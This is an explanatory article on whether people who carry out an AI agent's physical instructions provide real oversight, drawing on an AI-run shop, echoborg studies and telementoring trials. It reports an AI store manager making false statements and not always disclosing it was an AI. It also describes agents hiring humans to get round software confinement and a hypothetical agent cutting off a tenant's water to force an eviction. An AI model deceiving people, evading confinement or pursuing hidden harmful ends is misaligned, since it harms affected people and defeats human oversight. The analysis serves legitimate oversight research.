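# Humans Who Carry Out an AI's Instructions Without Understanding Them: What Oversight They Provide

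## People who carry out instructions from an AI

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, using software much as a person would to send email, place orders and spend money. Because it has no body, it has to get a person to do physical work such as filling a shelf or unlocking a door, either by hiring someone or by instructing whoever is at hand. Those people often cannot judge whether an instruction is sound, and they may not know its purpose. Whether they still act as a safeguard on the agent is a question for AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems.

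One example is Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, rented the premises for three years, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. By the time the shop opened on April 10, 2026, Luna had found contractors and painters and advertised for staff, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Luna also designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours and commissioned a muralist, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The founders told Leib, for *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), that they only watched while Luna interviewed 20 applicants by phone. Luna sometimes offered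 the job after about three minutes, and it turned away people who knew a lot about AI because they had never worked in retail.

The staff do the physical work that Luna cannot, such as putting goods on shelves, opening the shop in the morning and watching for shoplifters. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two full-time workers. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, names two hires, Felix and Kaia. The Times counted three people on the payroll by late April. Felix Johnson, the store lead, communicates with Luna over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Attendants like him greet customers and restock, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Sales also go through Luna, since the goods have no price tags and customers have to pick up a telephone to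 ask what something costs.

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs all the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", as the company wrote in a launch post quoted by Lichtenberg. According to Luna's web page, a failure of the shop would be Luna's own, "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". That claim is hard to reconcile with who signed the lease and who employs the staff.

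Luna made many mistakes. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, kept buying candles, and got the staff schedule so wrong that the shop had to close for three days in its first weeks. An OECD incident database entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, also reports that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and made false statements about signing the lease and ordering products. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press stories, so it deserves less weight than the original reporting. This all happened in the spring, when Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's tablet, so the early error rate is probably a poor guide to the present one.

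Luna made almost all of these errors without going through an employee. It paid by card and wrote its own listings, so a shop assistant presumably couldn't have known about the toilet seat covers until they were delivered. Johnson thought the stock was "very all over the place", but choosing it was not his job.

### Director and executor

The *director* is whoever decides the steps and issues the instructions, whether a human expert or an AI. The *executor* is the person who physically carries them out. At Andon Market, Luna is the director and Johnson is an executor. He is also a *human proxy*, meaning an executor through whom an AI agent affects the world beyond its own software. A nurse who follows a surgeon's spoken instructions over a video link is an executor but not a human proxy, because no AI is acting through her.

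If the procedure is new to the nurse, the arrangement is called *telementoring*, which is live remote guidance of a person through a procedure in which they have little or no experience. Telementoring is the closest human counterpart to an AI that directs an unskilled person, because remote experts have guided novices through work that the novices could not have done alone.

An AI's direction can be very loose. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes one of Luna's employees, who described being supervised by "a damn near non-entity" and called the job the easiest he had ever had. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew approval, but a colleague bought the snacks anyway. On another occasion, Luna ordered the same colleague to "STOP" because nobody else was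 minding the shop.

So an executor can ignore an AI director. But there is no report that whoever bought the snacks had spotted a flaw in Luna's reasoning. Oversight is the ability to detect that an action is wrong and to get it stopped or corrected, and disobedience provides only the ability to stop it.

### Other people in the loop

Andon Labs writes in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". But "human in the loop" covers several different jobs, and the remark could be true of one and false of another.

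A person who approves an AI's proposals sees each one before anything happens, and their whole job is to say yes or no. Luna's first dismissal of an employee, in August 2026, went roughly this way. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, but the handbook had dropped out of Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to search for the rules and to consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways and advised giving the news in a conversation, which meant that a human had to do it. The lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and then carried it out, so they were approvers first and executors shortly afterwards. They could have prevented a wrongful dismissal because they reviewed the case. If Luna had only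 sent one of them to deliver the message, with no file to read, that person would have been a much weaker check.

A monitor watches the AI act and can step in, but the action goes ahead unless the monitor does something. The founders were monitors while Luna hired its staff and during the weeks of lateness, until they intervened. Monitors can compare many actions, which an executor with one errand cannot do. Luna also does a good deal of watching people at Andon Market, and Stan lists security cameras among the tools it uses to run the shop.

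The expert who takes an AI's advice is the easiest to confuse with an executor. When a physician treats a patient according to a program's suggested diagnosis, the program is an adviser because she decides the steps, although to an observer she appears to be following its instructions. She also has years of training with which to judge the suggestion. Without that training, the same suggestion would be an instruction, whatever the people involved called it.

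Compared with all of these, an executor is in an unusual position. The executor can physically prevent a step by not carrying it out, but nobody has asked for the executor's judgement, and the executor may have little knowledge to base a judgement on.

### The echoborg

In the extreme case, a person provides an AI with only a body and a voice. Stanley Milgram, the psychologist famous for his experiments on obedience, began studying this arrangement in the late 1970s, with a human in place of the AI. He trained people to hold conversations by repeating, word for word, what someone else told them through a hidden earpiece. He called such a pairing a *cyranoid*, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet courts a woman through a handsomer man. Practised speakers trail their source by about 250 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable, according to *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie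 and Corti, 2016). When Milgram supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children in interviews with teachers, none of the teachers noticed.

An *echoborg* is a person who speaks words supplied by a chatbot instead of a hidden human. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports three experiments with echoborgs at the London School of Economics, mostly using Cleverbot, a chatbot that drew its replies from its past conversations with people online.

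One experiment was a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversing with them. Each judge typed messages for ten minutes to Cleverbot and to a real person, and either read the replies on a screen or heard two women speak them. All 21 judges who read the replies identified the human, as did 18 of the 20 who listened. This difference was not significant, but the human voice raised the chatbot's average rating for human-likeness from 2.14 to 4.05 on a ten-point scale.

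In another study, the researchers told 58 participants that their conversation partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read the words as text, 11 believed a person was imitating a machine. Of the 28 who sat opposite a woman who spoke the words, 22 believed this.

In the experiment most relevant to human proxies, the instructions did not mention chatbots. The 41 participants expected a ten-minute chat with another volunteer but talked to Cleverbot or one of two prize-winning chatbots. Of these participants, 21 read the chatbot's replies as text, and 20 heard a woman speak them face to face. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 readers said they felt they had been talking to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who faced the speaker. The face-to-face group did notice something strange, but they attributed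 it to the woman. Fifteen of them suspected acting or a script, and as a group they were less comfortable than the readers (3.44 against 5.52 out of ten).

This is a problem for anyone who counts on human proxies as a safeguard, because it suggests that a proxy can remove a check that other people would otherwise provide. The evidence is thin in places. The groups were small, one person did all the speaking in each of the last two experiments, and the participants knew they were in a laboratory, which Corti and Gillespie think may have encouraged them to suspect that the speaker was acting. The chatbots also conversed poorly by current standards, and the fifteen suspicious participants would probably have had much less reason for suspicion with a current model.

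By design, the speaker exercises no judgement over the words, but she does control her body. Shadowing speech is not very demanding, and a rehearsed speaker has enough attention left to match her gestures to her words, such as by shaking her head on the word "no". She must therefore follow the meaning at least well enough to act it out. Presumably she could also fall silent if a sentence appalled her. But her one agreed task is to repeat what she hears, she has about a quarter of a second between hearing a word and saying it, and she does not know how the sentence will end.

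Unlike the woman, the researchers in the next room did change what the chatbot said. They typed the participant's remarks into the program, read the reply and spoke it into a microphone for her to repeat. Because Cleverbot has no consistent identity, they had decided to replace its answers to questions about its name, occupation and home with stock lines such as "I'm from London". Like the woman, they relayed the chatbot's words, but they could see the whole reply before passing it on and knew what reply was needed for the experiment.

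### What the executor understands

That contrast suggests two questions about any executor. Does the executor understand the step well enough to tell whether it is correct, and does the executor know what the step is for?

| | Knows the purpose | Does not know the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the step** | A barista whose AI manager suggests cooking eggs in an unsuitable oven | A courier whom an agent pays to move one parcel |
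| **Does not understand the step** | A novice whom a remote surgeon guides through an operation | An untrained person who rewires a cabinet on an agent's instructions, for an end nobody has explained |

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm under an AI agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays what happened when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The staff told Mona that they could not cook them. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. They caught this mistake before anyone acted on it because they knew about eggs and ovens and understood that the goal was to feed customers. They had no chance to catch mistakes in the ordering, because Mona could buy 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches without needing a person to carry out the purchase. The baristas eventually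 set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strange things Mona had bought.

Johnson is in a similar position in San Francisco. He understands shelves and customers, and he knows that the shop is an experiment. "We're not pushing sales", he told Axios.

A courier can tell whether he has picked up the right parcel and whether the address exists, but not whether the parcel should be moved at all. AI agents can now easily commission such errands through RentAHuman, a marketplace that, according to its founders' description on Y Combinator's site, lets agents pay people for physical tasks. The worker may not know that the instructions come from an AI. Luna, an AI that dealt with job applicants, disclosed that it was an AI when they asked directly, but did not always do so unprompted.

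By contrast, the novice in the operating theatre knows that the patient is supposed to live, and she would recognise some disasters as they happened. But she cannot tell whether the surgeon has just told her to cut in the wrong place. Because she knows the purpose, she can compare the result with it, but only after she has made the cut.

In an invented but plausible case, an AI speaks to a man through an earpiece, telling him which panel of a cabinet to open, which cable to move and which number to read out. He has no training in electrical work, and nobody has told him what the cabinet controls. He can still refuse, he may have a general sense of what looks dangerous, and he can tell someone afterwards what he did. How much oversight does he provide if one of the instructions is wrong, or if all of them are right but serve a harmful end?

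## The argument that a human executor is a safeguard

The optimistic answer is that the man at the cabinet provides a good deal of oversight, because the AI cannot touch the cabinet without him. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. The AI needs a person to carry out the physical step.
2. That person will notice if an instruction is bad.
3. Having noticed, the person will refuse.
4. The refusal will stop the action.

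If all four hold, a bad instruction gets no further than the person who receives it.

The first premise is true of most physical work today, but it applies to fewer actions than it seems to. Luna bought the toilet seat covers with a debit card, without needing a person to make the purchase. Hiring people can also weaken a different safeguard. Engineers confine an agent by restricting what its software can reach. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent gets round those restrictions when it pays for someone's physical presence or for access that depends on someone's identity.

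### The case for the executor

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, makes the historical case. People who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. Anthropic thinks this need "acts as a natural check", and worries that AI workers will remove it by making those people unnecessary. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the same worry about autocracies. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, says that they still depend on humans to carry out orders, and that humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". The same reasoning supports treating a human executor as a safeguard, because the check should still work as long as an AI needs people to carry out its instructions.

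But both passages are about orders that the person receiving them can easily tell are wrong. Anthropic writes of "clearly illegitimate actions", and one of its examples is a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, whom the soldier can see.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Amodei finds the need for people much less reassuring. He calls an AI's lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the fear that AI could take over the world, but replies that AI could use or build robots, and that people already do plenty of things for others they have never met. The two passages are consistent if people hold back because they know what an order amounts to, not because they are reluctant to work for a stranger.

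A human executor also slows things down. An AI may think many times faster than a person, but the person still has to travel to the building and find the right door. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some automated systems, such as the one that controls fuel injection in a car, run too fast for anyone to step in before something goes wrong. The executor's own step never has this problem, because it can't happen faster than he does it.

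Recruiting people used to take time as well. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), security experts have generally assumed that attackers must find accomplices through slow channels, such as dark-web forums or personal contacts, which limits the size and speed of an attack. That delay is disappearing, because an agent can now hire people through software alone. RentAHuman, which offers this, reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch in February 2026. The job itself still takes time, but that helps only if someone uses the time to check it.

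The executor is also a witness, who can tell the police more about the job than a payment record shows. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), which examines how criminal law should treat agents that hire people, notes that an agent gains the five senses of whoever it hires. For instance, it could ask a courier whether food smells bad before he delivers it. But the courier may also smell something that the agent did not ask about.

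A human executor also brings ordinary moral sense, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 390 people wrote instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Another 975 people received these instructions and earned money for following them. Nearly everyone given an honest instruction followed it, but about half of those told to cheat fully, by reporting the highest result whatever the die showed, refused. Language models from 2023 and 2024 received the same instructions and mostly cheated when told to.

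So putting a person in the chain added a check that those machines did not provide. But only a few cents were at stake, and the dishonesty was in the wording of the instruction, so noticing it took no skill. Physical work for an AI can go wrong in ways that are much harder to see.

### Three ways for a job to go wrong

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that manages flats for a landlord hires a handyman to close one of two basement stopcocks (the valves that shut off the water). The left one feeds Flat A and the right one feeds Flat B.

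Suppose a pipe has burst in Flat A. The agent tells the handyman to close the left stopcock, and he closes the right one. This is an *execution error*, in which the executor carries out a correct instruction wrongly. He is unlikely to catch it, because he thinks he did what he was told. The agent has a better chance than he does if it has a camera or asks him to describe the valve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends treating human involvement as "a control channel with its own failure modes", and confusing left with right is a common one. This error counts against the executor as a safeguard, because it wouldn't have happened with a remotely operated valve.

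Now suppose the agent has an outdated plan of the building and tells him to close the right-hand stopcock. When he does, Flat B loses its water and Flat A keeps flooding. This is an *instruction error*, in which the director gives a wrong instruction. A handyman who traces the pipes first could catch it. A student who took the job for twenty dollars probably couldn't, at least until someone in Flat B complained.

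In the last version, the landlord has told the agent to have Flat A empty by March, and no pipe has burst. The agent has worked out that a tenant without water will leave. It tells the handyman to close the left stopcock, he does, and the water goes off in Flat A. In a case of *hidden harmful purpose* like this one, each instruction is correct for its end, but the end is harmful and nobody has told the executor about it. In a similar scenario of Krook's, a user sets a lawful objective and an agent commits a crime in pursuing it. In criminal law, an *innocent agent* is someone whom another person uses to commit an offence and who lacks the knowledge that would make them guilty. Krook expects the liability of hired workers to depend in the same way on what they knew.

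From the basement, the handyman can't tell the burst pipe from the eviction, because the instruction, the valve and the sound of the water stopping are the same in both cases. Plumbing skill wouldn't help, since the fact he lacks is about Flat A. He could learn it by going upstairs and knocking on the door, but nothing about the job gives him a reason to.

### Control, oversight and what each requires

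Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, which they think laws and standards confuse. In their terms, *control* works before or during an operation to prevent failures. A dose limit on an infusion pump is control, and so is a person who can shut a machine down. *Oversight* works mainly after the event or from a management level. It detects failures, corrects them and gives people reasons to avoid future ones through, for example, audits, appeals and accident reports. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm also needs control, because without it the overseer can only watch.

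An executor has some control. Manheim and Homewood cite an older definition of control as the capacity "to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and the handyman can terminate his part of the action by going home. But they also argue that control depends either on limits set in advance or on immediate human judgement about what is allowed. Nobody has given the handyman any limits, so his control depends on his judgement. He can use that control well only if he can detect that something is wrong, and detection is the one thing Manheim and Homewood think all oversight must have.

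He could also provide oversight afterwards by reporting what he did. If the tenant of Flat A complains to the housing authority, that report might be valuable. But it would not have kept the water on, and people who call an executor a safeguard presumably have prevention in mind.

Researchers list similar requirements for an overseer in different words. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the causal power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions (here, wanting to reduce the risk). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge requirement into steps. A cue must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In practice, an executor needs information, competence, time and authority.

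The handyman usually has time, unless the agent tells him that the ceiling is about to come down. If he knows about pipes, he is also competent to catch the wrong valve. In the eviction he lacks information, and competence can't make up for that. Even where competence is relevant, it doesn't guarantee that a person will notice a problem. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI whose performance steadily declined. Only 12.5% reported noticing the decline before anyone asked them about changes.

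The handyman has authority over his own actions, but probably none over the agent. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. His refusal is a pseudo-option if the agent then books somebody else.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. If that is right, an innocent agent cannot effectively oversee the act they are innocent of. Legal and moral responsibility do not always coincide, but in the eviction the handyman had neither, because of the same lack of knowledge.

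Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to someone and train them for it. By that definition, an executor who hasn't been assigned oversight provides none. This seems too strict for judging how much protection executors give in practice, because the baristas in Stockholm objected to cooking eggs in a high-speed oven although nobody had made it their job to object. The lack of an assignment is still a good reason not to count on such catches. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to both use a system and oversee it, like a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program and overrides its errors, so an employer could explicitly assign oversight to an executor.

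### The chance of stopping a bad instruction

The last three premises each describe something that may or may not happen, and the argument needs all of them to happen in a row. That gives a formula:

P(stopping a bad instruction) = P(notice) × P(refuse, given notice) × P(refusal is effective)

The last factor is the chance that the executor's refusal works, given that they noticed the problem and refused. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying the three does not assume they are independent. Noticing has to come before the action, so an executor who sees the mistake only when the water stops in the wrong flat counts as not having noticed.

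All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Notice | Refuse, given notice | Refusal is effective | Bad instructions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% |
| He always refuses if he notices | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 16% |
| His refusals also always work | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| He notices far more, with the rest as at the start | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Every factor is high | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

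A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. An executor who notices one bad instruction in five will stop at most one in five, however willing he is to refuse and however firmly everyone respects his refusal. In the bottom row, even an executor who is very good at everything lets more than a quarter of bad instructions through.

In the die-roll experiment, noticing was easy and a refusal was final, so the first and last factors were probably close to 1. The result of about half is therefore roughly the middle factor alone. It doesn't estimate the chance that the handyman in the basement prevents an eviction, because there the first factor is close to zero.

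The factors also vary from one instruction to the next. An executor who notices 20% of bad instructions might notice every crude one and none of the subtle ones. The average is still a useful guide if the bad instructions are honest mistakes, but it is a poor guide if the director is trying to deceive the executor, because the director can choose subtle ones.

The formula also helps explain the appeal of the historical argument, because it shows how several weak checks can add up to a respectable one. If a plan needs ten people, each has an independent 8% chance of stopping it, and any one of them is enough, the chance that somebody stops it is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. But this depends on each person having a separate chance to notice something wrong. If the director divides the work so that nobody's share looks wrong, each person's chance of stopping the plan is zero, and adding more people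 does not help.

### Refusing the right instructions

The formula leaves out refusals that have nothing to do with noticing something wrong. The handyman might turn down the eviction job because he is tired or dislikes basements. The tenant would keep her water, but his refusal doesn't count because he would have turned down the burst pipe job for the same reason.

Two rates are therefore necessary. The *hit rate* is the share of bad instructions that an executor refuses, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good ones it refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent issues 1,000 instructions, of which 10 are bad. One executor refuses 30% of each kind, or 3 bad instructions and 297 good ones. Another also refuses 30% of the bad instructions but only 2% of the good ones, or 3 bad and about 20 good.

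Their hit rates are the same, but only the second executor's refusals are informative. Of the first executor's 300 refusals, 1% concern a bad instruction, which is the same as the share of bad instructions overall, so his employer learns nothing from a refusal. About 13% of the second executor's refusals are justified, so each would be worth investigating.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates two things that a hit rate mixes together. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, a detector has a sensitivity, written d′, which is its ability to tell signal from noise, and a response criterion, which is how readily it raises the alarm. In the simplest version of the theory,

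d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first executor has a d′ of 0 and the second has one of about 1.5.

The distinction matters because many obvious remedies change only the criterion. If somebody warns the first executor that he could go to prison, he may start refusing 60% of all instructions, good and bad, which doubles his hit rate but leaves his d′ at 0. The second executor could also reach a hit rate of 60% by becoming more cautious, but with the same d′ he would then refuse about 10% of the good instructions instead of 2%. To improve on that trade-off, he would have to get better at telling bad instructions from good ones, for example by learning more about the building or the purpose of the job.

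*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same two rates to people who receive advice from an AI, but reverses the labels, so that a hit means accepting correct advice. It counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. That restriction points to a difficulty for unskilled executors, who often have no first answer. The student in the basement, for example, has no opinion about which stopcock to close until the agent tells him.

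### A veto and a check

Every executor has a *veto*, the power to prevent a step, over his own part of the work. The veto becomes a *check* only if he uses it more readily on bad instructions than on good ones. According to the World Economic Forum's July 2026 essay *The oversight paradox*, European regulators already ask for more than a veto when a person reviews an automated decision. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. The essay warns that when experts lose their skills as AI takes over their work, their approval can shrink to "a signature". An unskilled executor is in that position from the start because he lacks the skills to begin with.

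A human veto can have some value even if it is no better than chance at stopping bad instructions. If the bad instructions would cause disasters and the good ones are trivial, an employer might accept losing 297 useful jobs to prevent three disasters. But a program that cancelled 30% of the agent's jobs at random would do equally well without needing a person.

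## How far remote direction can carry a novice

An executor can carry out an instruction well without knowing enough to judge it. Military doctors have tested how far this goes through trials of telementoring, because a ship or a battlefield may have a medic but no surgeon. These trials are a guide to what an AI might achieve through someone who could not have planned the work.

### Inside a telementoring session

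*Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring* (Rojas-Muñoz, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes such sessions in detail. US Navy corpsmen, who are enlisted medics, performed a cricothyroidotomy on a mannequin in Virginia while surgeons guided them from Indiana. In this emergency operation, the operator cuts through a membrane at the front of the neck and inserts a tube so that the patient can breathe. To imitate a battlefield, the researchers blew smoke into the room and played gunfire and helicopter noise.

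The corpsman wears a headset with a camera and a see-through display. The surgeon sees the neck from the corpsman's viewpoint on a large touchscreen, with a delay of about a second. Software removes the jitter caused by the corpsman's head movements. They talk over speakerphones. When the surgeon draws on the touchscreen, the headset makes the drawing appear on the mannequin. The surgeon can circle the membrane, draw a line to show where and how long to cut, or place a picture of a scalpel to mean "Incise here".

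The corpsman feels for the landmarks, cuts the skin, then exposes and cuts the membrane. The corpsman then slides the tube in towards the lungs, inflates the cuff around it and checks that both sides of the chest rise. On average, the corpsmen asked for instruction or confirmation five times per procedure, with questions such as "Should I make the incision longer?" The surgeons made about nine drawings and four corrections, such as telling a corpsman who thought the job was done to check for breath sounds on both sides. Guidance took 1 minute 47 seconds of a procedure that lasted about four and a half minutes, so the corpsmen worked without instructions for more than half the time.

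Each corpsman did the operation twice, in random order, once with the headset and once with only the surgeon's voice. Of the 19 whose results counted, 17 (89%) succeeded with the headset and 12 (63%) with the voice alone. The headset helped most with inflating the cuff and checking that air was reaching both lungs, steps a mentor needs to see to judge. Over the speakerphone, the surgeons had to rely on what the corpsmen told them. There was a mentor both times, so the trial measures how much it helps when the mentor can see, but not how the corpsmen would have done alone.

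The participants may have done fairly well because they were not really beginners. They had six months to 15 years of experience as first responders, and some had practised the operation as many as seven times. Among the 12 who had practised it fewer than three times, 83% succeeded with the headset and 58% without, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Rojas-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that even the least experienced already knew how to do some of the steps.

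### Less experienced hands

*Telementorship in Underway Naval Operations* (Wessels, Roper and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest success. Surgeons in San Diego used a video link and the same type of headset to guide novice corpsmen aboard the hospital ship USNS *Mercy*, under way in the Pacific. The patients were simulated casualties of an onboard explosion. All 12 corpsmen completed every task at the first attempt. On average they took 46 seconds to apply a tourniquet, 70 seconds to release trapped air from the chest with a needle, and a little over five minutes to insert a chest tube. The cricothyroidotomy took them 274 seconds, almost exactly as long as it took the more experienced corpsmen in the smoke-filled room. In a scenario with an injured child, all five corpsmen inserted a chest tube at the first attempt, in just under nine minutes on average.

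This was a pilot to test whether the arrangement was feasible, and a perfect score from 12 people doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If one corpsman in five would normally fail, 12 successes in a row would still happen about 7% of the time.

A live expert may not be necessary. In *To Watch Before or Listen While Doing?*, Kirkpatrick, Tomlinson and colleagues (2022) asked 24 search-and-rescue technicians who had never inserted a chest tube to do so on a surgical simulator. An expert guided 11 of them remotely, and the other 13 watched an instructional video just beforehand. All 11 mentored technicians placed the tube successfully and safely and secured it properly, as did 12 of the 13 who had watched the video, a difference that was not statistically significant. The video group had more mishaps: one technician cut himself, one failed to puncture the lining of the chest, and one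 placed the tube barely adequately. The mentored group was faster overall, but slower excluding the time the other group spent watching the video.

A recording supplied most of the expertise needed for a standard job on a standard body. Kirkpatrick and colleagues presume that the live mentor prevented failures by troubleshooting, which a recording can't do. Live mentoring should have a greater advantage with real patients, because their bodies differ.

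Carruezzo, Goglia and colleagues (2026) did use real patients in *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair*. Three surgical residents at an Italian hospital performed 45 hernia repairs, 15 under each of three arrangements. In the first, a senior surgeon stood at the table and stayed silent unless the resident got into trouble. In the second, the surgeon at the table taught. In the third, the surgeon at the table was silent again, but another surgeon watched through the resident's smart glasses and gave spoken guidance.

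| | Silent surgeon at the table | Teaching surgeon at the table | Remote mentor, plus silent surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local anaesthetic given correctly | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| Skin cut correctly | 73% | 80% | 100% |
| Spermatic cord isolated correctly | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Nerves identified correctly | 73% | 93% | 100% |
| Mean operating time | 45 min | 44 min | 61 min |

Only the differences in the anaesthetic, the spermatic cord and the operating time were statistically significant. On the other steps, residents in every group were right more than 85% of the time.

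These percentages probably overstate how well remote mentoring worked. The senior surgeon who scored all 45 operations knew which arrangement each one used and was also the remote mentor, so in the telementored group the surgeon was scoring the results of their own teaching. The residents were also less like novices than anyone on the *Mercy*, since they were three or four years into surgical training and had led up to 19 hernia repairs each. They always had a specialist within arm's reach who could take over, which a courier or handyman working for an AI agent does not have.

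*From the operating room to the cloud* (Yadav, Balkhy and Gundeti, 2026) cites a synthesis of 66 studies in which telementoring appeared about as safe and effective as in-person mentoring, although most of the studies had weak designs.

### Software that directs the hands

Software has directed novices in ultrasound for several years. To get a useful picture of the heart, the operator must position and tilt the probe precisely, which normally takes a lot of practice to learn. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Caption Guidance, the first program to guide people through taking medical images in real time. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the screen shows the operator how to move the probe and how good the current picture is, and the program records a clip automatically once the picture is good enough.

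In the main trial of this program (Narang et al., 2021), eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts found 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the left side of the heart and any fluid around it, and 92.5% adequate for assessing the size of the right side. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz et al., 2025) reported a similar result for the lungs. Nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists scanned 176 patients who were short of breath, and a panel of five experts judged 98.3% of the examinations good enough for a diagnosis. Ultrasound experts also scanned the same patients without the software, and their results were not better to a statistically significant degree.

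Results outside the big trials are less impressive. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, tested software from the company behind Caption Guidance in rural and remote Australia, where specialists are scarce. Six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers scanned 181 patients. They got diagnostic pictures from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients, from the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both in only 45%. They had more training than Narang's nurses, who received one hour of teaching and nine practice scans. The two studies graded pictures differently, so their results are not exactly comparable. Wright and colleagues consider the software better suited to occasional use when no specialist is available than to routine work.

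Sometimes the software helps only people who already have some skill. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality* compared 14 novices, given 20 minutes of teaching, with 10 doctors who had two or three years of ultrasound training. The program gave live advice on improving the picture, but only the experienced doctors' pictures got better. A companion study with groups of the same size, *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant*, found no immediate benefit for a view of the abdomen. That program labelled organs and graded the picture, which is closer to giving advice than giving directions.

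Almost all of these trials measure whether the picture was adequate. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI as a "digital mentor" for ultrasound, notes that this measure is usual, as is short training. It is a limited test of medical value, because an adequate picture can still lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it is quite informative about direction, because it shows that someone can produce what an expert needs without being able to interpret it.

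### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work takes weeks, and a mistake may not show for days, whereas moving a probe takes minutes and the software can check the result immediately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received objectives but no instructions or human guidance.

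Access to the models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with access completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming rates of about 40% with access and 19% without. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants with access did tend to get further through the individual tasks.

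*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) is a reanalysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It suggests that the models didn't help novices because they often gave wrong advice, rather than because hands-on skill can't be taught through chat. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 advise more accurately than those in the trial, which date from the summer of 2025. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with a current model.

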